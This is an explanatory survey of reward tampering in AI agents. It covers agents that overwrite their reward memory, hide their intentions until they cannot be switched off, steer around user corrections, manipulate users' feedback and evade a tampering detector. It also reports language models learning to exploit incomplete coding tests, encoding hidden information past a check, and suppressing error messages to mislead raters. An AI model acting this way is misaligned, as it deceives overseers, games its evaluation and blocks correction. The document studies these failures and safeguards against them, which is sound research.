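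Assumption 3 depends on which explanations are simple for a learning system. For an agent that has only played chess, "winning earns reward" is a much shorter theory than one that includes a planet, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that holds the result. The agent might never give the longer theory much weight. But an agent that writes software and books flights has to model computers anyway, so the theory about the memory cell adds little complexity. The assumption is therefore most doubtful for narrow systems and becomes more plausible as agents do more varied work.

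Assumption 4 is hard to deny for an agent with many possible actions, because only one of its possible tests needs to be easy and safe. But operators of a real system can guard its reward channel. If they keep the database behind access controls and check it against other records, a test can be both difficult and risky. They would have to make every test difficult or risky, though, and they might fail against an agent that is better than they are at finding loopholes.

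Assumption 1 is the most disputed. Cohen and colleagues mean it to cover hypotheses about how the environment produces reward, and their idealised agent chooses actions to maximise the reward it expects. Knowing where reward comes from gives an agent a reason to tamper only if it pursues reward. An agent that instead wanted the box to show a high number could accept μ_prox as the correct theory of its reward and still see no point in holding up a piece of paper, since the paper wouldn't change the number on the box.

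### Working it out without a test

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a version of the argument in which the agent does not have to experiment. They compare the agent to a bear cub whose trainer rewards tricks with fish. Once the cub grows up and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and no longer has a reason to do the tricks.

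Reinforcement learning theory places the mechanism that provides reward outside the agent's environment, so the agent can earn more reward only by changing the world in ways the mechanism scores highly. Bengio and colleagues point out that in practice the mechanism is a computer, and an agent that acts in the real world shares an environment with it. Whether the reward comes from a person's feedback or a program, it is stored as a number in that computer's memory, and the training procedure uses this number to adjust the agent.

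Suppose an agent has learned to carry out many kinds of request. A simple agent may just associate reward with doing what people ask. One that understands computers and reinforcement learning could notice that in every past success, a high value was written to the same memory location, and infer that writing a high value there itself would be enough to get reward. It would also expect to get more reward this way than by doing its tasks, because it could have the maximum at every step, even when it has no request or cannot fulfil the one it has.

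Bengio and colleagues therefore call tampering the uniquely correct way for the agent to generalise from its training. They also class it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits the training data but is not the one its designers wanted. The two descriptions are compatible because tampering gets the agent the most reward but is not what the designers were asking for.

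In this version, the agent needs a good world model and a deep understanding of machine learning, since it must be confident about an action it has never tried. This version also gives the agent a reason to influence people. Operators who discovered the tampering would stop it, so the agent would do better to behave well and hide its intentions until nobody could switch it off.

Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment that casts doubt on the word "correct". Researchers rewarded an agent in a video game if and only if it collected a coin, which normally lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end. We could say that the agent had a mistaken theory of its reward, or that it had no theory at all and had merely got into the habit of running to the end.

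### The objection that reward only shapes habits

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, develops the second description into a general objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that deep reinforcement learning will not in general produce agents that value reward for its own sake. He describes reward as a mechanism that changes the agent's network by strengthening whatever computations led up to the reward, not as information for the agent about how good an outcome is.

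The update rule of a simple policy-gradient method, a common kind of model-free training, shows what he means. A network with weights w takes action a in state s and receives reward R. Training then changes the weights:

w ← w + α R ∇_w log π_w(a | s)

Here π_w(a | s) is the probability the network gave the action, the gradient ∇_w points in the direction that would make the action more likely, and α sets the step size. The reward R appears only as a multiplier. A high R makes the same action more likely next time, but the rule doesn't require the network to represent, predict or pursue R.

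Turner imagines an AI that has been rewarded in training for picking up trash. Its network has learned something like a rule to grab any trash in the middle of its view. Suppose the AI then learns, correctly, that pressing a certain button would trigger the reward update. It can predict that if it pressed the button, training would strengthen the decision to press, and it would press more often in future. But this prediction gives it no reason to press, because training has strengthened its thoughts about trash and never any thought about getting reward.

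Turner argues that an agent trained by reinforcement learning need not make reward its goal. Some reinforcement learning algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action, which he says a real agent doesn't have to do. If reward had to become an agent's goal, he argues, a person's own learning algorithm could force her to become a drug addict. But someone who foresees what a drug would do to her goals can refuse the first dose, and then her brain never reinforces taking it.

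This account does not rule out tampering. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent updates to its values that it would not endorse. The operators would lose control of the reward mechanism either way, but an AI that pursues reward would keep pressing the button, while the one Pope describes would stop anyone from using it to change the AI's interest in trash.

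### Agents that plan with a reward predictor

The objection is much weaker against an agent that plans. Such an agent can have a learned reward predictor, r̂, and a model of the environment, and choose the plan with the highest total predicted reward. It doesn't need to have pressed the button before, because its designers built it to compare plans this way. A plan to press the button scores well if the agent's model predicts that doing so leads to high reward.

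*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, follows up an argument between Turner and the writer Gwern. Gwern held that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner agreed that the algorithms Gwern had in mind do optimise reward, and explained that his own post was about model-free policy gradients.

Even for planners, the appeal of pressing the button depends largely on what the predictor r̂ responds to. If r̂ takes a simulated picture of the room and counts the trash in the bin, pressing the button scores nothing, because it puts no trash in the bin. If r̂ instead represents how the reward signal arises, pressing the button scores very well. This is the choice between μ_dist and μ_prox again, in one component of the agent. Designers can influence that choice, for example by having the agent judge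 future states with its current reward function, a principle that Everitt, Kumar and Hutter defend in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*.

Many agents have a critic, either alongside a separate reward predictor or in place of one. The critic is a network that learns to estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation, and the agent favours plans that the critic rates highly. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on aligning model-based agents of this kind, criticises a plan for steering them. He expects the plan to lead to a powerful AI that is a bit like a human sociopath, indifferent to whether people live or die. It would cooperate with people only while that served its own interests, and then turn on them.

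A critic learns from past rewards, so it has to extrapolate when it rates an action the agent has never taken. It might rate a plan to press the button highly because the plan ends in reward, or poorly because the plan is unlike those that earned reward before. The fact that such an agent plans is therefore not enough to predict whether it will tamper. But if the critic rates tampering highly, planning lets the agent tamper at the first opportunity.

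A model-free method can also produce a network that pursues reward, if the training tasks require it. Suppose a system faces a series of unfamiliar video games and gets fifty attempts at each. No fixed set of habits will work well across them, so the system has to treat the score as evidence about what counts as success, find out what raises it, and do that. A network that has learned this strategy might apply it elsewhere, including to its own reward. Someone on Turner's side could reply that people play new games well without wanting points for their own sake, perhaps because they are competitive or enjoy the game. This is true, but a competitive player who found a way to edit the scoreboard might still use it.

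Turner is right that training an agent on a reward does not by itself make that reward the agent's goal, and the coin experiment shows how far the goal can differ from the reward. Cohen and colleagues' argument holds for agents that plan for predicted reward, keep learning what produces it, and understand their own situation. It would apply to a model-free agent only if training had given that agent the same kind of goal. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which kind of agent developers will build and how such agents will generalise to new situations.

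The dispute matters less for the gardening viewer. Hooking her on true crime would help a recommender reach its goal if it pursues minutes of watching rather than database entries, or if it pursues the entries but cannot edit them. A purely habitual recommender can still pick up the behaviour by chance.

### Language models that predict their evaluators

Both sides can agree that a capable agent may learn how its reward arises, whatever it then does with that knowledge. There is now some evidence that language models learn this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI test had mainly been trying to understand how the scorer worked. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model a general strategy of modelling the evaluator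 as separate from the task.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for this knowledge as it formed. They trained language models on programming problems and rewarded them for the share of tests they passed. The models saw only the problem statements. The tests were incomplete, and the researchers knew of three ways to cheat them, one of which was to return an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with, including the right answer. A second, complete set of tests measured whether the programs worked but did not affect the reward. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

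In the main experiment, which used a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. On the complete tests, it peaked at 0.49 around training step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of the programs were hacks.

At each stage of training, the researchers also showed the model a fixed set of problems with candidate solutions. They asked whether each solution was correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass while failing the real task. Two other language models graded the answers. The model's ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the evaluator's verdict at about step 47, and its ability to explain an exploit at about step 103. Sustained hacking began only at about step 164.

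Beigi and colleagues scored each checkpoint by the share of known hacks for which the model showed all three abilities. This score helped to predict later hacking. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of programs were hacks, those with a high score reached an average hack rate of 37% twenty steps later. Checkpoints with a low score reached only 25%, even though they were already hacking 15–30% of the time.

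They then copied a partly trained model, which was hacking about 40% of the time, and continued its training with different rewards:

| Reward after the switch | What happened |
|---|---|
| Incomplete tests with two of the three exploits blocked | Hacking shifted to the remaining exploit, which made up 85–91% of hacks |
| Complete tests | Hacking fell to 3%, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73 |
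| Complete tests for 80 steps, then the original ones | Sustained hacking returned after 22 steps |
| Random numbers | Hacking fell to 4–7%, and the combined score fell back to about 0.15 |

Training on the complete tests thus stopped most of the cheating without removing the knowledge behind it. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed the directions in the model's internal activations that corresponded to the three abilities. This lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. It also made the model fail more often in ordinary ways on the incomplete tests, so Beigi and colleagues do not present it as a remedy without side effects.

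The wording of the questions weakens the evidence a little. The researchers mentioned a limited evaluator, such as an incomplete set of tests, and asked the model what the evaluator might miss. This measures whether a model can analyse an evaluator when prompted, which is easier than thinking of it unprompted. The researchers found less of this reasoning in the model's chain of thought than in its answers, and take this as a sign that the chain of thought understates the model's knowledge. The hints in the questions could explain part of the gap, but not why the answers changed during training, since the questions stayed the same.

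Beigi and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, the kind of training Turner's post discusses, so a model can learn a good deal about its evaluator without an explicit planner. But Turner's account of how a model comes to cheat also fits these results. Nobody told the model when the reward changed, and its hacking moved to the remaining exploit over dozens of further training steps, as one would expect if reward were strengthening some habits and weakening others. The experiment does not show that the model had made reward its goal.

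## Influence on the feedback from which the reward is learned

Minutes watched is a crude measure, so the video service might instead ask viewers every week how glad they are to have watched what they did, train a reward function on their answers, and retrain it as new answers come in. The recommender would then maximise something closer to what viewers want. But it would also influence the viewers whose answers determine its future rewards, and some answers produce a reward function that is easier to score highly on.

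Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's improper influence on how its reward function is trained or updated. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write an update itself and installs a reward function that always gives the maximum reward. The recommender would have to influence people instead, for instance by encouraging habits that lead viewers to give high ratings.

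### Rocks, diamonds and a user

Everitt and colleagues study the problem in a gridworld, a small simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its designers want only diamonds there. Two adjustable numbers, Θ_diamond and Θ_rock, set the reward that the agent observes at each step t:

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area)

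Each number is either +1 or −1. The designers mistakenly start the agent with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the numbers to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also flip either number by stepping on that number's own square.

Suppose the goal area contains one diamond and one rock. The two objects cancel out under the initial numbers, so the reward is 0, and it is also 0 after the user's correction. If the agent sets both numbers to +1, it receives a reward of 2 at every step, although the intended values would give 0.

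Nothing about the board itself makes this tampering. It counts as tampering because the designers assumed that the agent would not walk around the user or step on the squares that hold the numbers. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best policy would be for five agent designs:

| Agent design | What it does in the gridworld |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will observe | Sets both numbers to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
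| Scores plans by its current reward function and foresees later changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Scores plans by its current reward function and ignores later changes | Does not avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
| Tries to learn a fixed, hidden reward function | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| Uses the reward function it would have learned under a safe policy | Predicts that this function would reward diamonds, and gathers them |

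### Scoring plans by the current reward function

An agent that scores plans by its current reward function evaluates every future step with the numbers it has now. At step k, it maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over later states S_t, whereas an ordinary agent would maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). This removes the agent's reason to set both numbers to +1. While its current function gives −1 for a diamond, a future in which it collects diamonds gets a low score, whatever reward it would observe by then. Everitt and colleagues trace this way of scoring plans to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for programs that can rewrite their own code.

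Changes to the reward function still affect what the agent will do later. If it steps on the user's square, it will go on to fetch diamonds and clear out rocks, which its current reward function scores as a loss. An agent that foresees this walks around the user, and so protects a mistaken reward function from correction. A recommender of this kind that had learned that a viewer loves gardening programmes would have a reason to withhold a questionnaire if she was about to use it to say she is tired of them.

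The alternative is an agent that plans as if it would always choose by its current reward function, even though it won't. It therefore expects to lose nothing from a correction and has no reason to avoid one. In the gridworld, the user stands on the agent's direct route, so the agent walks over the user's square, is corrected, and soon starts gathering diamonds. This success depends partly on the layout, because the agent doesn't seek correction either. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would keep gathering rocks.

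Another drawback is that an agent indifferent to losing its reward function won't protect it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), summarising a 2016 paper by Everitt and others, lists self-modification through indifference as a risk of such agents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two versions depends on whether it is more important that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that the user can change it.

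These results rest on assumptions that a real system could easily break. The reward function must be private, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect it, the agent might gain from changing it to persuade them that it will cooperate. Updates must also carry no information about how the world works, or an agent that foresees them might provoke a correction to learn from the user's reaction. And the reward function must judge only states of the world, without caring which reward function the agent has at the time. The agent that ignores later changes can do without the assumption about information, because it plans as if it would never see the updates. (All this becomes harder to apply when the user's preferences are themselves part of the state that the agent can change.)

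Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea into a practical training method. The agent first trains on data that contains no cheating. After that, whenever it receives an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of it, one with the new experience and one without. The agent then uses its current estimates of reward and value to score how each copy would behave. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

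They tested the safeguard on their own version of rocks and diamonds, in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10 while the designers still want diamonds. Ordinarily trained agents exploited the flawed reward, but agents with the safeguard did not. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each, the safeguarded agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

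Much of the protection seems to have come from the clean initial data. When Opryshko and colleagues dropped the comparison between copies and froze the reward predictor after initial training, the agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, though it failed badly where the predictor contained errors. Without initial training, the full method did no better than ordinary learning. In most of the tests, the method could also simulate the copies' behaviour using the environment's true dynamics, but nobody knows the true dynamics of human beings. On the robot tasks, the method made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

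When feedback comes from people, a safeguard that rejects whatever scores badly under the agent's current estimates might also reject a user's correction. In this version of the gridworld, the agent starts with the right reward and a switch makes it wrong, but in Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent starts with the wrong reward and the user corrects it. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated initial estimates "can entrench bad preferences".

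### Learning a reward that the agent cannot change

A direct learning agent doesn't treat any reward function in its memory as final. It tries to maximise the intended reward function, Θ*, which it cannot observe, and treats what the user says and does as evidence about it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2016, works in this way. The person knows the goal, and the machine has to infer it from her behaviour. Given data D from the user, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

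P(Θ* | D) ∝ P(D | Θ*) × P(Θ*)

The agent cannot alter Θ*, so if it forged the user's answers, it would only mislead itself. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like the earlier ones but applied to the user's data, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make it more informative about Θ*. If the designers added a source of corrections to the gridworld that the agent knew to be untrustworthy, the agent would disregard it.

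The agent needs a model, P(D | Θ*), of how people express what they want. It cannot learn this model from experience, because it never observes Θ* and so cannot compare people's answers with what they actually want. The designers have to specify it. They often assume that people are "Boltzmann rational", meaning that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption does not describe data that the agent has tampered with.

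Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds and, according to its model, she names the right one nine times out of ten. If she says "rocks", the agent becomes 90% confident that she wants rocks. But if something the agent did frightened her into saying "rocks" whatever she wanted, her answer is not evidence of what she wants, and the agent should have stayed at 50%. If its model doesn't account for fear, the agent will reach the wrong conclusion without ever having planned to manipulate her. The model can also err in the other direction. If it treats her corrections as random noise, the agent will not change its mind however often she corrects it. Ignoring a correction is sensible if the correction is wrong, but an agent with a faulty model of the user cannot reliably tell whether it is.

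People may also not yet know what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a user who tries several genres of film before finding that she likes thrillers best. They study what an observer could infer from the choices of someone who is still learning, which depends on how that person learns.

An observer may try to infer a person's preferences while she is still learning them herself. If the only information it has about her learning is that her choices become, on average, as good as always choosing the best option, it can identify that option but can't be sure of estimating how much she values the others. For any estimation method, there is a learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to time. If she chooses with Boltzmann-style random errors and her own estimates of what she likes gradually become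 accurate, the observer can learn the values of all the options by averaging her past choices, provided it has a measure of how noisy they are. An assistant that has identified only her favourite film has little basis for recommending another when that one isn't available.

Seeking informative data can itself cause trouble. If an agent does not know whether the user wants rocks or diamonds, its expected reward from guessing is zero, since +1 and −1 are equally likely. If a reliable answer would let it earn a reward of 1 per step for the next 1,000 steps, the answer is worth about 1,000 to it. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about her preferences. This agent would be pursuing more informative data, the one aim their result still allows. Unless it already believes that she strongly prefers not to be upset, nothing in its calculation outweighs the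 gain from interrogating her.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, ask in general when an agent that learns its reward function while acting can steer what it learns. In their running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as her goal. Being a banker is easier. The banker reward function, R_B, yields 10, and the doctor reward function, R_D, yields 1. Whether the child can steer her own learning depends on what the parents would say:

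| What the child believes about her parents | If she asks her mother | If she asks her father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on banker or doctor with equal probability | Half R_B, half R_D | Half R_B, half R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Half R_B, half R_D | Half R_B, half R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will certainly say banker and her father doctor | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

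A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function that it should expect to end up with. To write this down, let h be a complete history of actions and observations, π the policy, ξ the agent's prior beliefs about its environment, and P(R | h) the probability that the process assigns to reward function R after history h. The condition is that

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h) R

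has the same value for every policy π, and that this remains true when one starts from any point partway through. Otherwise the process is riggable. In the last row of the table, the sum is R_B if the child asks her mother and R_D if she asks her father, so she is choosing her goal.

A process is uninfluenceable if learning about the reward just means learning facts about the environment. There must be some rule that gives the right reward function, or at least a probability for each one, in every possible environment μ. The agent's beliefs about its reward then follow from its beliefs about which environment it is in:

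P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

When the parents agree, such a rule is easy to find, because the right career is the one they both favour. When their answers are independent, no such rule exists. In one possible world, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. A child in that world becomes certain of R_B if she asks her mother and certain of R_D if she asks her father. The rule would therefore have to make both R_B and R_D right in the same world.

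A riggable process can lead an agent to choose actions that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother costs 1, whichever goal the child ends up with, and the mother will certainly say banker. The child gets 10 − 1 = 9 by asking her mother and 1 by asking her father, so she asks her mother. Yet she would have been better off avoiding the cost, whether judged as a banker or as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of choice. They also prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabeled so that the best policy does make it.

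### What an agent can still manipulate in an unriggable process

An unriggable process prevents the agent from making one reward function more likely overall, but the agent may still be able to choose the circumstances in which it gets each one. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent normally gets a reward of 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions, so that it is rewarded for a black win when it plays white and for a white win when it plays black. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would normally win half its games and can nearly always lose when it tries, the swap roughly doubles its expected reward, and the agent then tries to lose, which is the opposite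 of what the designers intended.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial equivalence between the two conditions. For any unriggable process, one can redescribe the environment so that an uninfluenceable process gives the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. But the new description may contain reward functions that nobody had in mind. For the child with independent parents, the new description works if the right goal in a world where both would say banker is 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D. This goal penalizes success as a doctor, which neither parent asked for.

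### The reward the agent would have learned

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their illustration, a reward function is written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope in an hour can write one itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximise the one that would have been there in an hour had it never been switched on, because nothing it writes can change that. In practice, the designers choose a safe default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. In the gridworld with the diamonds, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there.

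They tested this with the child's problem on a small grid. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and lost 0.1 for every move. Until it asked a parent, the ordinary learning process gave it an equal mixture of the two reward functions. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to go straight to the mother, so her answer defined the correct career.

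| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money: 4.9 by its own count, −0.1 in truth | Goes straight to the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer, and does as he says: 5.2 by its own count, 2.45 in truth | Asks the mother and does as she says: 5.0 |

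When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary agent knows this and avoids asking, because it gets more reward from its unresolved mixture of goals than it would after hearing their answer. It is behaving like the agent that walks around the user to keep gathering rocks. When the mother would say banker, the ordinary agent asks a pointless question, because it gets the full banker's reward only if it has heard her say so.

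The comparison in the last row depends on which default policy the designers chose. When the parents disagree, the mother is right only because of that choice. If the default had been to visit the father, the ordinary agent's 5.2 would have been correct.

The grid also makes the counterfactual easy to estimate, because the agent either knows in advance what the mother would say or can walk over and ask her. The video service would have to predict what a viewer would have said after a year without its recommendations. It could learn something from viewers who received no recommendations, but it would have to assume that they are otherwise like the viewers who did. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent can learn to make such estimates if people's feedback depends on stable causes that work the same way in the real and the imagined world. They also warn that both direct learning and the counterfactual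 approach can require a lot of computation.

Even a perfect estimate could make the agent disregard legitimate corrections. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase and its owner tells it to be more careful with her china. Under the safe policy, the robot would have stood still and the vase would have survived, so she might never have mentioned china. The robot could therefore ignore her complaint. Everitt and colleagues state more generally that the agent may ignore an update that nobody would have made under the safe policy.

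Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody would ever change the learning process. The agent would then have no reason to stop its users from replacing that process if it went wrong.

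### Decoupled approval

The designs above all change what the agent tries to maximise. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead change which action the feedback is about. Their agent asks a supervisor how much she approves of an action, given its long-term consequences, and learns to choose the action she approves of most in the current situation. In the usual arrangement, she judges the action the agent has just taken. If that action tampered with her feedback, the feedback on it is already corrupt when the agent receives it.

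Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks about the other, k. Only the answer about k affects training:

θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s)

This is the same policy-gradient rule as before, where θ stands for the network's weights, but k replaces the action taken, and the feedback that the agent observes, d̃, which may be corrupt, replaces the reward. Uesato and colleagues compare this method to having an agent describe each action to a person and get her verdict before carrying it out.

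Suppose an agent has two actions. It can pick up an apple, which the supervisor rates at 1, or interfere with her feedback, which she rates at 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating she gives. It currently chooses each action half the time. If it always asks about the action it has just taken, picking up the apple gets 1 and interfering gets 10, so training favours interference. If it instead chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it took, the extra 10 is added to half the ratings of each action, on average. The average rating is then 1 + 5 = 6 for the apple and 0 + 5 = 5 for interference. The apple's rating is higher by 1, as it would be without interference.

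The proof generalises this arithmetic. It assumes that corruption adds some amount, c, to the feedback and that the amount does not depend on the question. Since a and k are independent, the expected update splits into two parts:

E[d̃ ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

Here δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval of k. The last factor is always zero, because making some actions more likely must make others less likely by the same total. Corruption of any size therefore has no effect on the average update.

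Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for actions they call self-aggrandising, which raise the feedback on questions about those same actions. An assistant that flatters its user might put her in a generous mood, so that she rates everything more highly, and the assumption would still hold. It would fail if the assistant persuaded her that flattery is good for her, because she would then rate only flattery more highly.

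Decoupling still gives some protection if such actions are rare. Suppose the user honestly rates flattery 1 point below an ordinary reply, but being flattered adds 10 points to her next rating if she is rating flattery. If the agent flatters her 2% of the time, her ratings of flattery rise by only 0.2 points on average, so training discourages flattery. If it flatters her more than 10% of the time, the average rise exceeds the 1-point gap and training reinforces flattery.

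### Tampering with blocks in REALab

To see what learning agents do when they can tamper, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a three-dimensional simulated world in which all feedback passes through physical objects. The usual type is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them along one axis is the number that the agent receives. The agent can push or throw the blocks like anything else in the world. If it moves the "offset" block, it corrupts only the next reading, but if it moves the "base" block, it corrupts every later one. (Lasting damage is also a concern for agents that improve their own code. According to *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026), parts that an agent has tampered with can carry over from one round of improvement to the next, so that the failures compound.)

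The blocks are meant to stand for people. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games. Her preferences are then easier to predict and satisfy, and her ratings go up. In REALab, the assistant would correspond to an agent that pushes the blocks apart.

Uesato and colleagues trained agents on a task in which small apples were worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

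| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
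| Comparison agent trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action and favours those with the highest estimates. The comparison agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients had the same rate, although its supervisor did not penalise tampering.

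Training the agents on approval of the action they took already produced most of the improvement over standard learning. These agents optimised only their next action, so they had no reason to look for the blocks, but they did throw blocks they came across on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. Uesato and colleagues warn that how much each change contributes depends on the task, because agents in another environment might come across opportunities to tamper more often on their normal route.

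In a check on a separate agent, the detector caught every episode that contained tampering. But an agent trained under the detector's penalty eventually learned to spin between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

The results are averages over only two training runs per agent. They also rely on an unusually good supervisor, a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained with access to the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent did not take and predict consequences that nobody will see. She would also have to do this very often, because most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps. The assumption about corruption does not strictly hold in REALab, but a pair of blocks is still a simple stand-in for a person, who can change her mind about one question and not another.

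When approval is computed from what happens after an action, rather than given by a supervisor, an agent can learn to influence the result. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested such a method, which they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A language model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then approve or reject the loan based on the rewritten text alone. In the simulated data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. To score the rewriting step, the researchers gave the text to a frozen copy of the model and checked whether it made the right decision. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and the frozen copy's decisions came to depend on it.

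They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on its actual results. This leaves the agent with a reason to make a step seem better than it is, and they acknowledge that it could gain by misleading a human rater about the step's likely results.

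## Influence on what evaluators see and believe

A rater whose preferences have not changed can answer honestly and still reward the wrong behaviour, because the agent has affected the evidence she judges by. Checking for changes in her preferences would not reveal this problem.

### A fake diamond on the lens

The simplest case involves no people. A reward function has access only to observations of the world, such as camera images. Everitt and colleagues say an agent tampers with these observations if it changes how they relate to what matters for the task in a way its designers did not intend. A robot that turns its head to change what its camera shows is not tampering. A self-driving car is tampering if it uses a bug to make its GPS receiver report that it has arrived, and then stops driving. This can happen even if the car's reward function is perfect and nobody has altered it.

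In the version of rocks and diamonds for this problem, the agent sees only four squares of the board at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area in its latest observation. By stepping on a special square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, which stays there as the agent moves. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

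Ring and Orseau described an extreme case in 2011, the "delusion box", a hypothetical device that the agent builds around itself and its reward function to control everything the reward function observes. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent also loses information it needs to act. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent avoids this loss when the two have separate observations, because it can cover the reward function's camera and still see where it is going.

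A human rater sees a summary, a log or a finished answer, while the agent sees the files, websites and error messages behind it.

### Raters who see only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when such a rater supplies the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the AI system learns to score well on the reward model. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to choose the option she expects to be better. Earlier theory assumed that she sees everything.

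In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The rater sees only the log. To her, the driver is worth 1 and CUDA is worth another 10, while a failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5. The assistant can also install CUDA with a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log shows the success either way. If it fails with the errors suppressed, the log shows only the driver, as it would if the assistant had never tried to install CUDA. Suppose that the rater objects to hidden failures and subtracts an extra 1 for each.

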